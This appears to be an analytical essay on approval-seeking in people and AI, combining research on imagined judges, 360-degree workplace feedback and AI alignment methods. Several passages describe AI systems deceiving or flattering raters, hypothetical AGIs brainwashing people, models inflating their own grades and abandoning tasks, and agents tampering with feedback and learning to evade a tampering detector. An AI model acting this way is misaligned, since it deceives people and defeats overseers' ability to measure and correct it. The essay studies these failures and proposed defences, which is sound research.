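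These experiments give little support to the idea that a passing reminder of a judge changes behaviour. They don't refute Byrnes, who is talking about people who think many times a day, without a prompt, of someone they admire. Spending five minutes with a list of words is very different from a devout person's lifelong habit of asking what God would think.

### Friends on television

In 1956 Horton and Wohl described the one-sided bond that viewers form with someone on the screen, who seems familiar to them but doesn't know they exist. Researchers call this bond a parasocial relationship. According to *The Impact of Fitness Influencers on a Social Media Platform*, it grows through repeated exposure and lasts beyond any one programme. *Harvesting easter eggs* distinguishes it from parasocial interaction, which is a viewer's sense, during a programme, of talking intimately with the performer.

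People know that these bonds are one-sided and value them anyway. In *People perceive parasocial relationships to be effective at fulfilling emotional needs*, Lotun, Lamarche and colleagues (2024) studied more than 3,000 people, who felt that such relationships helped them manage their emotions. *When TV neighbours become good friends*, a paper about fans of the soap opera *Neighbours*, reports that people with stronger bonds to a character feel a greater sense of belonging and are more likely to shift their attitudes and behaviour towards that character's.

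Nadia's favourite programme is about a scrupulous detective, Inspector Hale. If she becomes more careful with the petty cash after watching three series, she may be imagining what Hale would think of her. But she may just be copying Hale, which doesn't require her to care about anyone's opinion. *A Longitudinal Study on the Effects of Parasocial Relationships and Breakups* explains that makers of health programmes rely on copying, since people are more likely to do something they have seen a character do than something they have only heard recommended.

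When somebody watches them, people usually do better at tasks they have practised and worse at unfamiliar ones. Gardner and Knowles (2008) found this pattern in people who worked in front of a picture of their favourite television character, but not in people who had a picture of a character they cared less about. The participants obviously knew that the character couldn't see them. The result suggests that affection for a fictional character can make people react as if the character were present, though the picture might also have produced the pattern just by exciting them. It doesn't show that anyone wanted the character's approval.

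Byrnes suspects that culture affects which images people respond to socially. In a footnote to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he speculates that before about 1300 to 800 BC, realistic images in the Near East seemed alive to adults. Mesopotamians fed and dressed the statues of their gods and took them to visit other statues. If this is right, whose approval an adult wants isn't fixed by nature, and an AGI could likewise come to want approval from the wrong beings.

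### A judge nobody can bribe

An imaginary judge has the advantage that Nadia can't manipulate him in the real world. She could win Owen's approval by lying to him, and an AGI that wanted people to admire it might go much further. Byrnes's notes describe one that brainwashes people into adoring fans and then alters their brains so that they can feel even more adoration. Because Inspector Hale is imaginary, Nadia can feel that he approves of her only by behaving in a way he would approve of or by changing her idea of him.

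The second option is the dangerous one. Byrnes mentions people who write themselves into fan fiction so that their hero can compliment them, though he adds that this is very uncommon. Nadia can get Hale's approval without writing anything. If she wants to take a longer lunch than she records, she can remember an episode in which Hale bent a rule for a tired colleague and decide that he would understand, and each time she does this, she comes to imagine him as a little more lenient.

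Beliefs about living people can go wrong in the same way, but there is something for them to be wrong about. Owen has a true opinion of Nadia, A, and he will eventually act on it. Her grandmother's approval is now a question of what she would have thought, and Hale has no opinion of Nadia at all. Predictive learning can't correct her estimate Â if the judge never does anything that she could predict. Whatever correction remains has to come from elsewhere:

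| The judge | Can Nadia deceive the judge? | What could correct her picture of the judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Owen, on holiday | Yes, when he gets back | What he does when he gets back |
| Her dead grandmother | No | Letters, and relatives who remember her |
| Inspector Hale | No | The episodes, and other viewers |
| A hero she made up | No | Nothing outside her own head |

A well-known character or a religious figure is therefore harder to reinterpret than a private one. If Nadia tells other fans that Hale would falsify his timesheet, they will object. One comment on *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* suggests that fictional approval has much the same constraints as approval from a group. This protection depends on the group, which can reinterpret its hero together. Another comment describes a hypothetical case in which copies of an AI come to want one another's approval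 instead of people's, after which the values of the whole group could drift.

### Wei Dai's objection

Byrnes said that his self-image might come partly from admiring a cartoon character, or Jesus, and that neither could supervise his work. In 2026 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, asked him whether this "fictional approval" was a promising approach for people or AIs. Dai didn't see how anyone could ground it, because if the imagined approval departs from what is actually good, "there is no feedback loop to correct it".

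Dai's complaint applies even if Nadia has a perfectly accurate idea of her grandmother. Her grandmother might have been wrong, or have had no views on the questions Nadia now faces. Because she is dead, she also can't notice that her advice turned out badly and change her mind, as a living adviser could.

Byrnes replied that his essay contained no plan for aligning an AGI, and that he didn't have one. He studies odd human motives to learn how motivation works, and an engineer might then use that knowledge to build something quite different. The Wright brothers learned from soaring birds, he wrote, but their plane didn't look like a bird. He thinks pride keeps some people true to their self-image even when those they love will despise them for it. In his view, this pride grows out of a lifetime of other people's approval, but it isn't a plan to get more of it.

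This does not answer Dai's objection. Wanting an imagined judge's approval can lead a person to defy everyone she loves. That is valuable if she is right and they are wrong, but the motive is just as strong if the judge she imagines has come to approve of the wrong things, and by then she has stopped listening to the people who could tell her.

### Whether people need occasional real contact

In his notes, Byrnes explores a closely related question through an imagined argument between a pessimist and an optimist. He says he went back and forth on the question for a long time.

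The pessimist uses Byrnes's own honesty as an example. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. He imagines this because he could be caught, even if he probably won't be. A superintelligent AI could think of lies that nobody could conceivably detect, so it might never imagine being caught, and then nothing would stop it from lying.

The optimist answers that Byrnes has misread his own feelings. He dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind much. Yet when he is confident that he is right, he hardly minds disagreeing with someone in public, even though he knows they will think less of him. He seems to be protecting his pride in being honest and correct, and he can fail to be either in private too. This is one man's introspection, but it separates other people's disapproval from failure by his own standards,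 which usually go together, and fear of exposure predicts the wrong result in both cases.

The pessimist grants that pride can work for a while, but argues that in the long run it needs real experiences of winning approval and getting caught. People become unstable or behave badly, the pessimist says, when they lack social contact or have unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's judgement, stayed fairly sane and humble. Neither side's evidence is strong. Isolation harms people in many ways, so the damage may have nothing to do with a lack of approval, and Lee had ministers, rivals and voters around him the whole time.

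Simple arithmetic shows why even rare contact could matter. Suppose Nadia's imagined Owen becomes more approving by 0.01 points a day, on a scale from −10 to +10, and each meeting with the real Owen removes half of the accumulated error. In the long run, the error just before each meeting settles at

days between meetings × 0.01 / 0.5

If they meet weekly, the error is 0.14 points, which is negligible. If they meet once a year, it is 7.3 points. If they never meet again, it grows until it reaches the end of the scale. Meetings also help less if Owen is too polite to say what he thinks. If each weekly meeting removes only 5% of the error, the error settles at 1.4 points, ten times the 0.14 points above.

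The optimist hopes the need for contact comes from an adjustable setting in the human brain, which programmers could change in an AGI. The pessimist doubts this because of what Byrnes calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose an AGI gets its gut reactions to honesty and dishonesty from outside labels, such as people's responses to its actions. Its designers can keep updating those reactions or eventually stop, and both choices cause problems.

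If the updates continue, the AGI will eventually encounter situations where the labels no longer match what the designers meant. People may respond warmly to a new kind of deception they can't recognise, and the AGI will learn to feel good about it. If the updates stop, the AGI's reactions stay fixed while its understanding of the world changes. Nadia's grandmother taught her to feel ashamed of giving customers short weight. Nadia may never feel that shame about buying fake reviews, because she learned it before fake reviews existed and doesn't think of buying them as the same offence. Byrnes adds that stopping the updates, by itself, produces things like phobias rather than a nice agent.

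An AGI that relied entirely on a dead or fictional judge would be on the second branch. Byrnes finds both branches intuitively unacceptable but leans towards the first, continued updating, partly because human society already works that way. If he is right, an AGI would have to keep learning from living people, who can correct its idea of them but whom it can also deceive. He also concludes that virtues such as honesty can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in certain setups, and he puts most hope in pride that grows out of the AGI's enjoyment of clearing up confusion.

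## What workplace ratings by others correct

Living people can correct Nadia's picture of them only if she finds out what they think. Many employers have a procedure for this. A manager's supervisor, colleagues of the same rank and subordinates fill in a questionnaire about her. She fills in the same questionnaire about herself, then gets a report that shows their ratings next to hers. Psychologists call this multisource feedback, or 360-degree feedback. Moreno (2020) reviewed 37 articles about it and found that employers are rapidly adding it to their formal appraisals.

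Suppose Nadia now manages five people, including Owen. Nadia, her subordinates and her supervisor each rate how well she listens, from 1 to 7. She gives herself a 6. The report shows that her subordinates gave her 4.2 on average, but not who gave which rating. Owen can therefore give her a 3 without criticising her openly, which people are reluctant to do. Nadia has only one supervisor, so she can tell who gave that rating. If the ratings also affect her pay, everyone has more reason to distort their ratings.

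If other people's ratings can correct a distorted estimate, they should do so here. They come from people who work with Nadia every day, and the report makes the gap between the estimate and the ratings hard to overlook.

### Inflated ratings and scrambled ratings

Self-ratings can disagree with other people's ratings in their average level or in how they rank people. Suppose a boss rates five employees, and consider two sets of ratings they might give themselves:

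| Employee | Boss's rating | Self-rating, inflated | Self-rating, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Owen | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Zoe | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Leo | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Priya | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| **Average** | **4** | **5** | **4** |

The inflated ratings correlate perfectly with the boss's but are all one point too high, so they would be completely correct if the boss told everyone to subtract a point. That wouldn't help the scrambled ratings, which have the right average but zero correlation with the boss's, because Nadia's rating is three points too high and Priya's is three points too low.

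Real self-ratings have both faults. Harris and Schaubroeck combined the existing studies in 1988. After correcting for measurement error, they found that people's self-ratings correlated at 0.35 with their supervisors' ratings of them and at 0.36 with their peers'. Supervisors' and peers' ratings correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.62. Heidemeier and Moser (2009), in *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, found almost the same result in data on 37,752 people. The correlation between self-ratings and supervisors' ratings was 0.22, or 0.34 after correction.

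A correlation of 0.22 is very weak. If both sets of ratings follow a normal curve, only 57% of the people who put themselves in the top half would also be in their supervisor's top half, compared with 50% by chance.

Agreement also depends on the job. Harris and Schaubroeck found less agreement among managers and professionals than among blue-collar and service workers. Heidemeier and Moser found that it depended mainly on the position's characteristics and on the use of performance indicators that don't require judgement. People can presumably agree more easily about how many invoices Nadia processed than about how well she leads.

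Heidemeier and Moser found that people in Western samples rated themselves, on average, 0.32 standard deviations higher than their supervisors rated them, so the average self-rating was higher than about 63% of supervisors' ratings. The gap varied with the setting, the scale's format and what the scale measured, so some of it may come from the questionnaire.

### Guessing the supervisor's rating

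To measure Â at work, researchers have to ask employees something like "how do you think your supervisor would rate your job performance?", because a self-rating doesn't measure Â. Some researchers do ask this, because it is easier than getting ratings from the supervisors.

In *Too good to be true?*, Cho, Berry and colleagues (2023) combined the studies that allowed a comparison between employees' guesses at their supervisors' ratings and the actual ratings. They concluded that the guesses are generally not a viable substitute. The guesses were especially poor in collectivistic cultures and for "citizenship performance", which covers voluntary contributions such as helping a colleague. For example, nobody counts how often Nadia stays late to help Owen, so she has little evidence of whether her supervisor noticed.

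Schoorman et al. had earlier recommended that researchers ask for these guesses. In their two field studies, employees' ratings matched their supervisors' better when the employees tried to take the supervisor's point of view than when they gave their own. The two findings are compatible, since people apparently know something about their supervisor's opinion beyond what they think of themselves, but not enough for the guess to replace the opinion.

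People can gain some of this knowledge quickly. In *Consensus and meta-accuracy in self-managing work groups*, students worked on a task in groups, rated one another and guessed how the others had rated them. After only thirty minutes, their guesses were more accurate than chance. But their accuracy could still have been low, and unlike employees, they had no salary review at stake.

### When the raters disagree

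Nadia's supervisor, peers and subordinates often disagree with one another as well as with her:

| Two ratings of the same person | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Her own and her supervisor's | 0.22 |
| Two subordinates' | 0.30 |
| Her supervisor's and a peer's | 0.34 |
| Two peers' | 0.37 |
| Two supervisors' | 0.50 to 0.65 |

The top figure is Heidemeier and Moser's. The next three come from Conway and Huffcutt (1997), in *Psychometric Properties of Multisource Performance Ratings*, who also found 0.50 for two supervisors. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, had estimated that figure at 0.52. The most recent estimate is 0.65, from *An updated meta-analysis of the interrater reliability* (2024), which draws on 132 samples and uses a method that stops a few very large ones from dominating the average.

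Disagreement among supervisors limits how well anyone could predict a particular supervisor's rating. Even if employees knew exactly what supervisors on average would think of them, their self-ratings would correlate with one supervisor's ratings at only √0.52 = 0.72, or √0.65 = 0.81 on the newer estimate, because each supervisor has quirks. But the actual correlation is 0.22, less than a third of either figure, so disagreement among supervisors can't be the main reason self-ratings differ from supervisors' ratings.

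Researchers who study job performance treat most of this disagreement as error, because they assume that Nadia has a true level of performance, which each rater sees imperfectly. Approval is different, because if Owen thinks she listens badly and Zoe thinks she listens well, both opinions are real. Nadia therefore has no single A to estimate, only one for each person. If three subordinates give her 6, 6 and 2, the report shows 4.7, and an agent that used this average would be trying to satisfy an opinion that none of them holds.

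If Nadia's colleagues see her differently because of their roles, as when subordinates as a group disagree with her supervisor, she can learn each group's view. If they disagree as individuals, she has to learn each colleague's view separately, which Kenny and DePaulo found people do badly.

Most of the evidence favours individual differences, though researchers dispute how strongly. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2002), in *The moderating influence of job performance dimensions on convergence*, found that two raters at the same level of an organisation disagree about as much as two raters at different levels. After they allowed for how hard some qualities are to rate, supervisors and peers seemed to mean the same thing by overall performance and productivity. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000) likewise found that a rater's role explained much less than the individual rater did. *Rater Source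 Effects Are Alive and Well After All* replies to this research, arguing that the earlier analyses understated the effect of the role.

Averages do at least cancel out many individual quirks. If two raters correlate at r, the averages of two separate groups of k such raters should correlate at

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For single subordinates, r is 0.30, which gives 1.5 / 2.2 = 0.68 for groups of five. That is higher than r for two single supervisors on any of the three estimates. A company that wants to know what people in general think of Nadia should therefore ask several of them. But Nadia can learn little from the average about Owen's opinion, so if she wants his approval in particular, she needs his own rating.

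Some raters are also better placed to judge than others. Loignon et al. (2024) found that how well a group's ratings predict a leader's effectiveness depends partly on how observable the behaviour is. Owen, for example, sees Nadia run meetings every week but never sees her negotiate the budget.

### Whether the gap itself is informative

Companies often sort managers into those who overrate themselves, those who underrate themselves and those who agree with their raters. Differences in effectiveness between these groups can come from the raters' scores alone, so they don't show that self-knowledge makes managers effective. Suppose Nadia and Zoe both rate themselves 5, while their peers give Nadia a 3 and Zoe a 6. Nadia counts as an overrater and Zoe as an underrater, and Zoe is the better manager. The peers' ratings are enough to explain this, because the two self-ratings are the same.

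Brutus, Fleenor and Tisak examined this problem in two data sets, using separate terms for self-ratings and peer ratings instead of categories. Peer ratings explained most of the variation in managers' effectiveness, and self-ratings explained much less. They measured effectiveness by supervisors' ratings, so strictly the result shows that peers' ratings predict supervisors' ratings. It still suggests that someone who wants to know how she is doing should look first at her colleagues' ratings, and only then at how far they differ from what she expected.

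### Feedback that lowers performance

Nadia now has her report, and the company hopes she will improve. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 measured effects of telling people how they had done on a task. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations. But more than a third of the interventions lowered it, and Kluger and DeNisi later pointed out that this contradicts the common belief that feedback usually helps.

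The average is therefore a poor guide to any one case. If the effects followed a normal curve with a mean of 0.41 and a third of them fell below zero, their standard deviation would be about 0.95, more than twice the mean. Kluger and DeNisi found that neither chance variation between samples nor the difference between praise and criticism could account for the negative effects.

Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback works by moving a person's attention between three levels. Suppose Nadia's monthly accounts are late and contain a mistake. Telling her that column four counts the tax twice directs her attention to the details of the task. Telling her that the accounts are two days behind the target directs it to the task as a whole and how hard she is trying. If she hears that her colleagues consider her a below-average manager, she will probably think about herself. Their analysis suggested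 that feedback becomes less effective as attention moves from the task towards the self.

Most of their data came from feedback on tasks, not from colleagues' ratings, so the analysis applies to Nadia's report only by extension. But her report is mostly a list of opinions about her, which is the kind of feedback their theory predicts will help least. The problem could be worse if Nadia has a strong drive for approval, though nobody has tested this directly. She would then care a great deal about the report, and much of her attention would go to who gave her the 3 and what they must think of her, leaving less for how she runs meetings.

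Later summaries report a similar pattern. CEBMa, a centre for evidence-based management, describes feedback as one of the most powerful influences on performance and cites an even larger average effect of 0.73 from John Hattie's review of 23 meta-analyses. CEBMa adds that the effects vary considerably with circumstances.

### Small gains over time

Smither, London and Reilly looked specifically at multisource feedback in 2005. They combined 24 studies that had followed managers over time and compared their later ratings with their earlier ones:

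| Who rated the managers | Average change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Subordinates | +0.15 |
| Supervisors | +0.15 |
| Peers | +0.05 |
| The managers themselves | −0.04 |

A gain of 0.15 would move an average manager from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The last row bears more directly on self-knowledge. After learning in detail how other people saw them, managers on average rated themselves almost exactly as before. The average may hide changes in both directions, if overraters lowered their ratings while underraters raised theirs. The result also doesn't show that their Â stayed wrong, because it measures how they rated themselves.

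*Disentangling the meaning of multisource performance rating source and dimension factors* (2009) raises the possibility that poor measurement partly explains the small gains. If Nadia's ratings depend heavily on who filled in the form, she can't learn much from them.

Smither and colleagues argued that some managers are much more likely to improve than others. The feedback has to show that a change is necessary, and the manager has to react well to it, believe that she can change, set suitable goals and act on them. Improvement requires all five conditions, which could explain why the average gain is so small. If each had an independent probability of 0.7, only 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% of managers would meet them all.

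A manager's ratings can also improve by chance. Suppose the five people on Nadia's team rate her one standard deviation below the average manager, and five different people rate her next year. Averages from two such groups correlate at about 0.68, so her expected score next year is 0.68 standard deviations below average, even if she hasn't changed. This rise of 0.32 is about twice the gain that Smither and colleagues found in subordinates' ratings. It would cancel out across all managers, because those who started high would tend to fall, but Nadia could easily credit her rise to a course she took on listening.

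### From a measured error to a better estimate

A company can easily find out how much its managers overrate themselves on average and subtract that amount from every self-rating. Even if the company knows the amount exactly, this removes the bias but leaves it knowing almost nothing about which managers their supervisors think well of. With a correlation of 0.22 between self-ratings and supervisors' ratings, the best possible prediction of each supervisor's rating has a typical error √(1 − 0.22²) = 0.98 times what it would be if the company ignored the self-ratings and predicted the same average for everyone.

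Asking the supervisors removes this uncertainty if they answer candidly. Once Nadia reads the report, her estimate of her supervisor's opinion is right. But she can still decide that he was in a bad mood, ignore the report, or accept it and assume that next year's new supervisor will be impressed. The evidence on feedback suggests that measuring her error is much easier than getting her to use the measurement.

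An AGI's programmers could train its world model directly on people's ratings, so it couldn't leave them unread as an employee can. But an approval-seeking AGI might use the ratings to improve the impression it makes rather than its work. People who readily adapt their behaviour to their audience get slightly better ratings from supervisors, but they don't do better on measures of results. Nadia could learn from her report to nod more in meetings, and her subordinates would then sincerely rate her higher for listening, even if she still didn't take their advice.

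## Ways to ground an approval signal in a designed agent

An employer can show Nadia her ratings, but can't make her use them. Programmers would have much more control over an AGI. They could read its internal states, decide when each part of it learns, and ask people privately what they think of its work. They could also choose whose approval counts, which parents can't do for their teenagers. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes suggests recognising the chosen people with an ordinary video classifier.

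True approval, A, would still be hidden in other people's minds. But programmers could use these powers to keep the agent's estimate, Â, closer to A than evolution has kept people's estimates.

### Labelling another person's feeling

The reward function first has to find the concept of another person's pleasure in the agent's world model. Byrnes lists three strategies for labelling it.

Programmers could give the agent human-like emotions. The agent would then use the same predictor to recognise another person's pleasure as it uses to recognise its own, as in the circuit Byrnes proposes for the brain. But this would require a detailed account of how human emotions work, which nobody has.

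Programmers could instead use interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activity represents. The agent would watch people, perhaps in a huge number of YouTube videos, and form concepts of emotion because they help it predict what people do. Programmers would then search its world model for these concepts and label them. Byrnes leans towards this strategy, though he worries that the labels won't stay correct as the agent learns.

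Or they could build the concepts by hand, the approach Byrnes doubts because the agent would still have to learn what they refer to.

Videos alone would not be enough for approval reward, because nobody in them is thinking about the AGI. Byrnes therefore expects that the AGI would also have to talk to live people, who might ask it to solve a problem and say "great!" when it did.

Some of the interpretability work is already possible in language models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged its internal activity over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average for all emotions. This gave them a characteristic pattern of activity for each emotion.

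The patterns reflected more than word choice. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous changed how active the patterns were. They also affected the model's choices. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity made the model more likely to choose that activity, and strengthening "hostile" made it less likely.

However, these patterns show which emotion matters at a given point in a text, and don't by themselves track what a particular person feels. A reward rule based on the "delighted" pattern couldn't distinguish Owen's delight from that of a character in his novel, let alone detect whether the agent had caused it. In one test, the "loving" pattern became active just before the model replied to each of twelve messages, including one about an eviction and one about a break-in. Sofroniew and colleagues connect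 this with the model's tendency to reply with empathy. If a reward rule used the pattern as a measure of the user's affection, the agent would get approval reward for its own sympathetic tone.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) already uses interpretability to supply rewards for open-ended tasks. However, training on a reward that depends on an interpretability reading may distort that reading.

### Keeping reward away from the estimator

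Programmers could train the estimator, the part of the agent that produces Â, only on how well it predicts people's verdicts. The reward would depend on Â but never adjust the estimator, so a high reward would not strengthen whatever in the estimator had made Â high.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested a simple version of this separation. Two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, did a task, then graded their own answers from 0 to 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. Africa and Ting defined grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy.

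On one-sentence summaries of news articles, grade inflation reached about 0.92 when the models' grades set their own reward and about 0.55 when they didn't. On judging whether film reviews were positive, it was only about 0.20 even when the grades set the reward. Llama mostly stopped doing the tasks once it could reward itself. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right.

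Removing the link between grade and reward therefore helped, but a large gap remained for summaries. Part of that gap may come from the accuracy measure, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference version, so a good summary in different words can score badly. The models also had no incentive to grade accurately, because the reward ignored the grade. An AGI's estimator would need such an incentive, and prediction error could provide it. Africa and Ting add that a more capable model might inflate its grades even without a reward for doing so, for instance to influence whether its developers release it.

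Programmers could also control when the estimator learns, much as the brain's predictors stop learning from imagined scenes in Byrnes's theory. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he says he doesn't know how the brain does this, but it is easy to write in code:

change in Â = gate × learning rate × (verdict − Â)

The gate is 1 when a real person has given a verdict and 0 otherwise. Suppose Owen dislikes Nadia's buns, a verdict of −1, and she imagines 99 times that he loves them, a verdict of +1 each time. An estimator that learned equally from all 100 verdicts would settle at their average, 0.98. With the gate, it learns only from Owen's real verdict of −1.

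However, the gate has to recognise a real verdict. If it opens whenever a camera detects a smiling face, the estimator will learn from polite smiles. The gate also doesn't stop the agent from getting reward from imagined approval, because it controls only learning.

### Waiting for the outcome

A person's verdict is a better label if they give it privately and after they know how things turned out. Privacy helps if they would otherwise hide their opinion, and waiting for the outcome helps if their opinion is sincere but the agent has misled them.

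Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied delayed feedback with a shopping assistant. In ordinary RLHF, someone rates the assistant's advice straight after the conversation and has to guess how the purchase will turn out. The assistant can raise its rating by making that guess too optimistic. In hindsight feedback, the rater sees the outcome before rating the advice.

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so the researchers simulated them. A larger language model played the customer. It decided what to buy, learned whether the product had the required feature, and then chose the better of two conversations. The simulated outcome didn't depend on what the assistant had claimed, so the assistant couldn't improve it by exaggerating.

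Then 200 people used assistants trained in one of the two ways, and rated them out of 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

| Training | Rating before | Rating after | Benefit to the customer | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The benefit was −1 for a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. Customers' first ratings of the assistant trained on immediate feedback did not correlate significantly with this benefit. Customers liked both assistants about equally at first, so an agent that estimated their immediate approval perfectly would have learned almost nothing about which assistant served them better.

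The result is encouraging, but the task involved questions with clear answers, such as whether a television had 8K resolution. Participants also chose from a few set questions and read prewritten replies. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower is better, hindsight training improved the score only from 0.685 to 0.667. Delay also wouldn't reveal what Owen thinks of Nadia's buns if he stayed polite about them for a year.

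Hindsight feedback is also in tension with MONA, whose developers found that agents could again learn multi-step tricks when approval depended on results. Liang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by keeping the simulated outcome independent of the assistant's claims. A programmer could also use late verdicts only to train the estimator, and have the agent choose each plan by the approval the estimator predicts. The agent would then not be rewarded directly for late verdicts, though it might still learn to influence the verdicts used to train the estimator.

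### Several estimators

A single estimator may be badly wrong about a plan unlike anything in its training data. Programmers could train several on different samples of verdicts and subtract a penalty when they disagree:

reward = average of the estimates − λ × their standard deviation

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose three estimators predict that Owen will rate a familiar plan 6, 6 and 5, and a strange plan 10, 9 and 0. The strange plan has the higher average, 6.3 against 5.7, but it also has the higher standard deviation, 4.5 against 0.5. With λ = 1, the strange plan scores 1.8 and the familiar one 5.2.

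All three estimators should predict the same person's verdict. If one predicted Owen's opinion and another Zoe's, the penalty would apply to every plan the two people disagreed about, even if the agent knew exactly what each of them thought.

The penalty also fails when the estimators share a mistake. If Owen praised everything in the training data out of politeness, the estimators will all confidently predict praise. Africa and Ting cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues on combining reward models, which are networks trained to predict people's ratings. According to its title, such combinations "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

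In 2025, Fu and colleagues proposed reshaping the reward to reduce reward hacking. *reward-lens* (2026) instead provides software for examining how a reward model reaches its score, by dividing the score among the model's internal components. The software also includes tests for reward hacking. Its developers tried it on two widely used reward models, with about 695 pairs of answers each. An engineer might use such a tool to find out whether predicted approval depended on an answer's warmth rather than its content, but would still have to fix the problem.

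### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

An agent can also influence the person who judges it. Suppose an office AI can either correct the accounts or flatter Owen, who rates its actions. If he thought about it calmly, Owen would rate correcting the accounts 1 and flattery 0. But flattery puts him in such a good mood that he adds 5 points to anything he rates that afternoon. If the agent asks him to rate each action right after taking it, correcting the accounts gets 1 and flattery gets 5, so the agent learns to flatter.

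Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose a solution. At each step the agent makes two independent draws from its current habits. It carries out one action and asks for feedback on the other, then learns only about the action it asked about. If it flatters Owen half the time, the ratings are:

| What the agent did | Rating for correcting the accounts | Rating for flattery |
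|---|---|---|
| Corrected the accounts | 1 | 0 |
| Flattered Owen | 6 | 5 |
| **Average** | **3.5** | **2.5** |

Owen's good mood raises both averages by 2.5, so correcting the accounts keeps its one-point lead and the agent learns to do that.

This works because his mood raises every rating equally. If the flattery instead persuaded Owen that flattery is good for the office, it would add 5 points only to his ratings of flattery. Flattery would then average 2.5, while correcting the accounts would stay at 1. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that such actions, which they call "self-aggrandizing", break their assumption. They suspect that the method may still work if the agent rarely takes such actions. In this example, correcting the accounts would score higher as long as the agent flattered Owen less than 20% of the time, because flattery would then average less than 0.2 × 5 = 1.

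The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks recorded its feedback, so it could change the feedback by pushing a block. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
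| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval and ignoring later rewards, as MONA does. The agent trained this way no longer went looking for the blocks, but still moved any it came across on the way to the apples. Decoupling reduced tampering to the level of an agent that gained nothing from tampering. With a different learning algorithm, it reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

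The tampering detector caught every case when the researchers tried it on an agent that hadn't trained against it. But the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector.

These experiments took approval from a network that had already learned the task, so they don't show how well people could provide it. People might also find it harder to judge an action the agent didn't take, because they would have to imagine the result.

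MONA later extended one-step approval to language models, but the agent still had an incentive to influence the approval of its current action. Decoupling could reduce that incentive, as long as the influence didn't specifically favour that action.

### Auditing the estimator

Programmers would also need to check the estimator against people's real opinions. Suppose they pick 100 cases at random, and the estimator gives each person a 0.9 probability of approving of what the agent did. The expected number of approvals is 90, but when the programmers ask each person privately, only 70 approve.

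Chance is a very unlikely explanation, because if the true rate were 90%, the number of approvals would usually be within about 6 of 90. With 70 approvals in 100 cases, the true rate is probably between 61% and 79%. The programmers could correct the estimator by replacing 0.9 with 0.7, which would make its average about right for cases like these.

The correction doesn't show which 30 people disapproved. Suppose half the cases were routine questions, and 48 of those 50 people approved. In the other half, the agent had given advice on personal disputes, and only 22 approved:

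| Kind of case | Original estimate | Corrected estimate | Private verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Personal disputes | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| **All cases** | **0.90** | **0.70** | **0.70** |

The corrected estimate is 0.26 too low for routine questions and 0.26 too high for disputes. Separate corrections would fix this, but the programmers would have to think to divide the cases that way.

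Subtracting the same amount from every estimate also leaves the agent's choices unchanged. If the agent expected approval of 0.95 for one plan and 0.85 for another, subtracting 0.2 gives 0.75 and 0.65, and it still picks the first. If flattery inflated the first estimate, the agent will keep flattering people.

A random sample may miss a rare mistake. If one case in 1,000 involves a plan that would horrify people, an audit of 100 cases has about a 10% chance of including one. An agent that searches for plans with high predicted approval may find such plans much more often than once in 1,000 cases. The programmers would therefore need to audit the plans the agent rates most highly as well as random ones, and repeat the audit as the agent's behaviour changed.

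Private verdicts can also be sincere but mistaken. An audit of the shopping assistant right after each conversation would have found fairly satisfied customers, many of whom later regretted their decisions. If the reward comes from a separate predictor, as in Byrnes's account of cross-talk, the programmers also have to audit that predictor.

### Whether to keep updating

Each audit produces new labels, so programmers again face Byrnes's dilemma about whether to keep updating the agent's gut reactions. The dilemma applies both to labels they attach using interpretability and to people's verdicts.

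Suppose programmers label the concept "she is pleased with me" and train the agent's reactions on what people write after using the agent. At first, "great!" usually means that someone liked the answer. Later, many people let their own AI assistants send the replies, and the assistants write "great!" to everyone. If the agent keeps learning, it will start to register approval whenever it deals with an assistant, and it might steer people towards using one. Byrnes sees this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once someone tries to maximise it.

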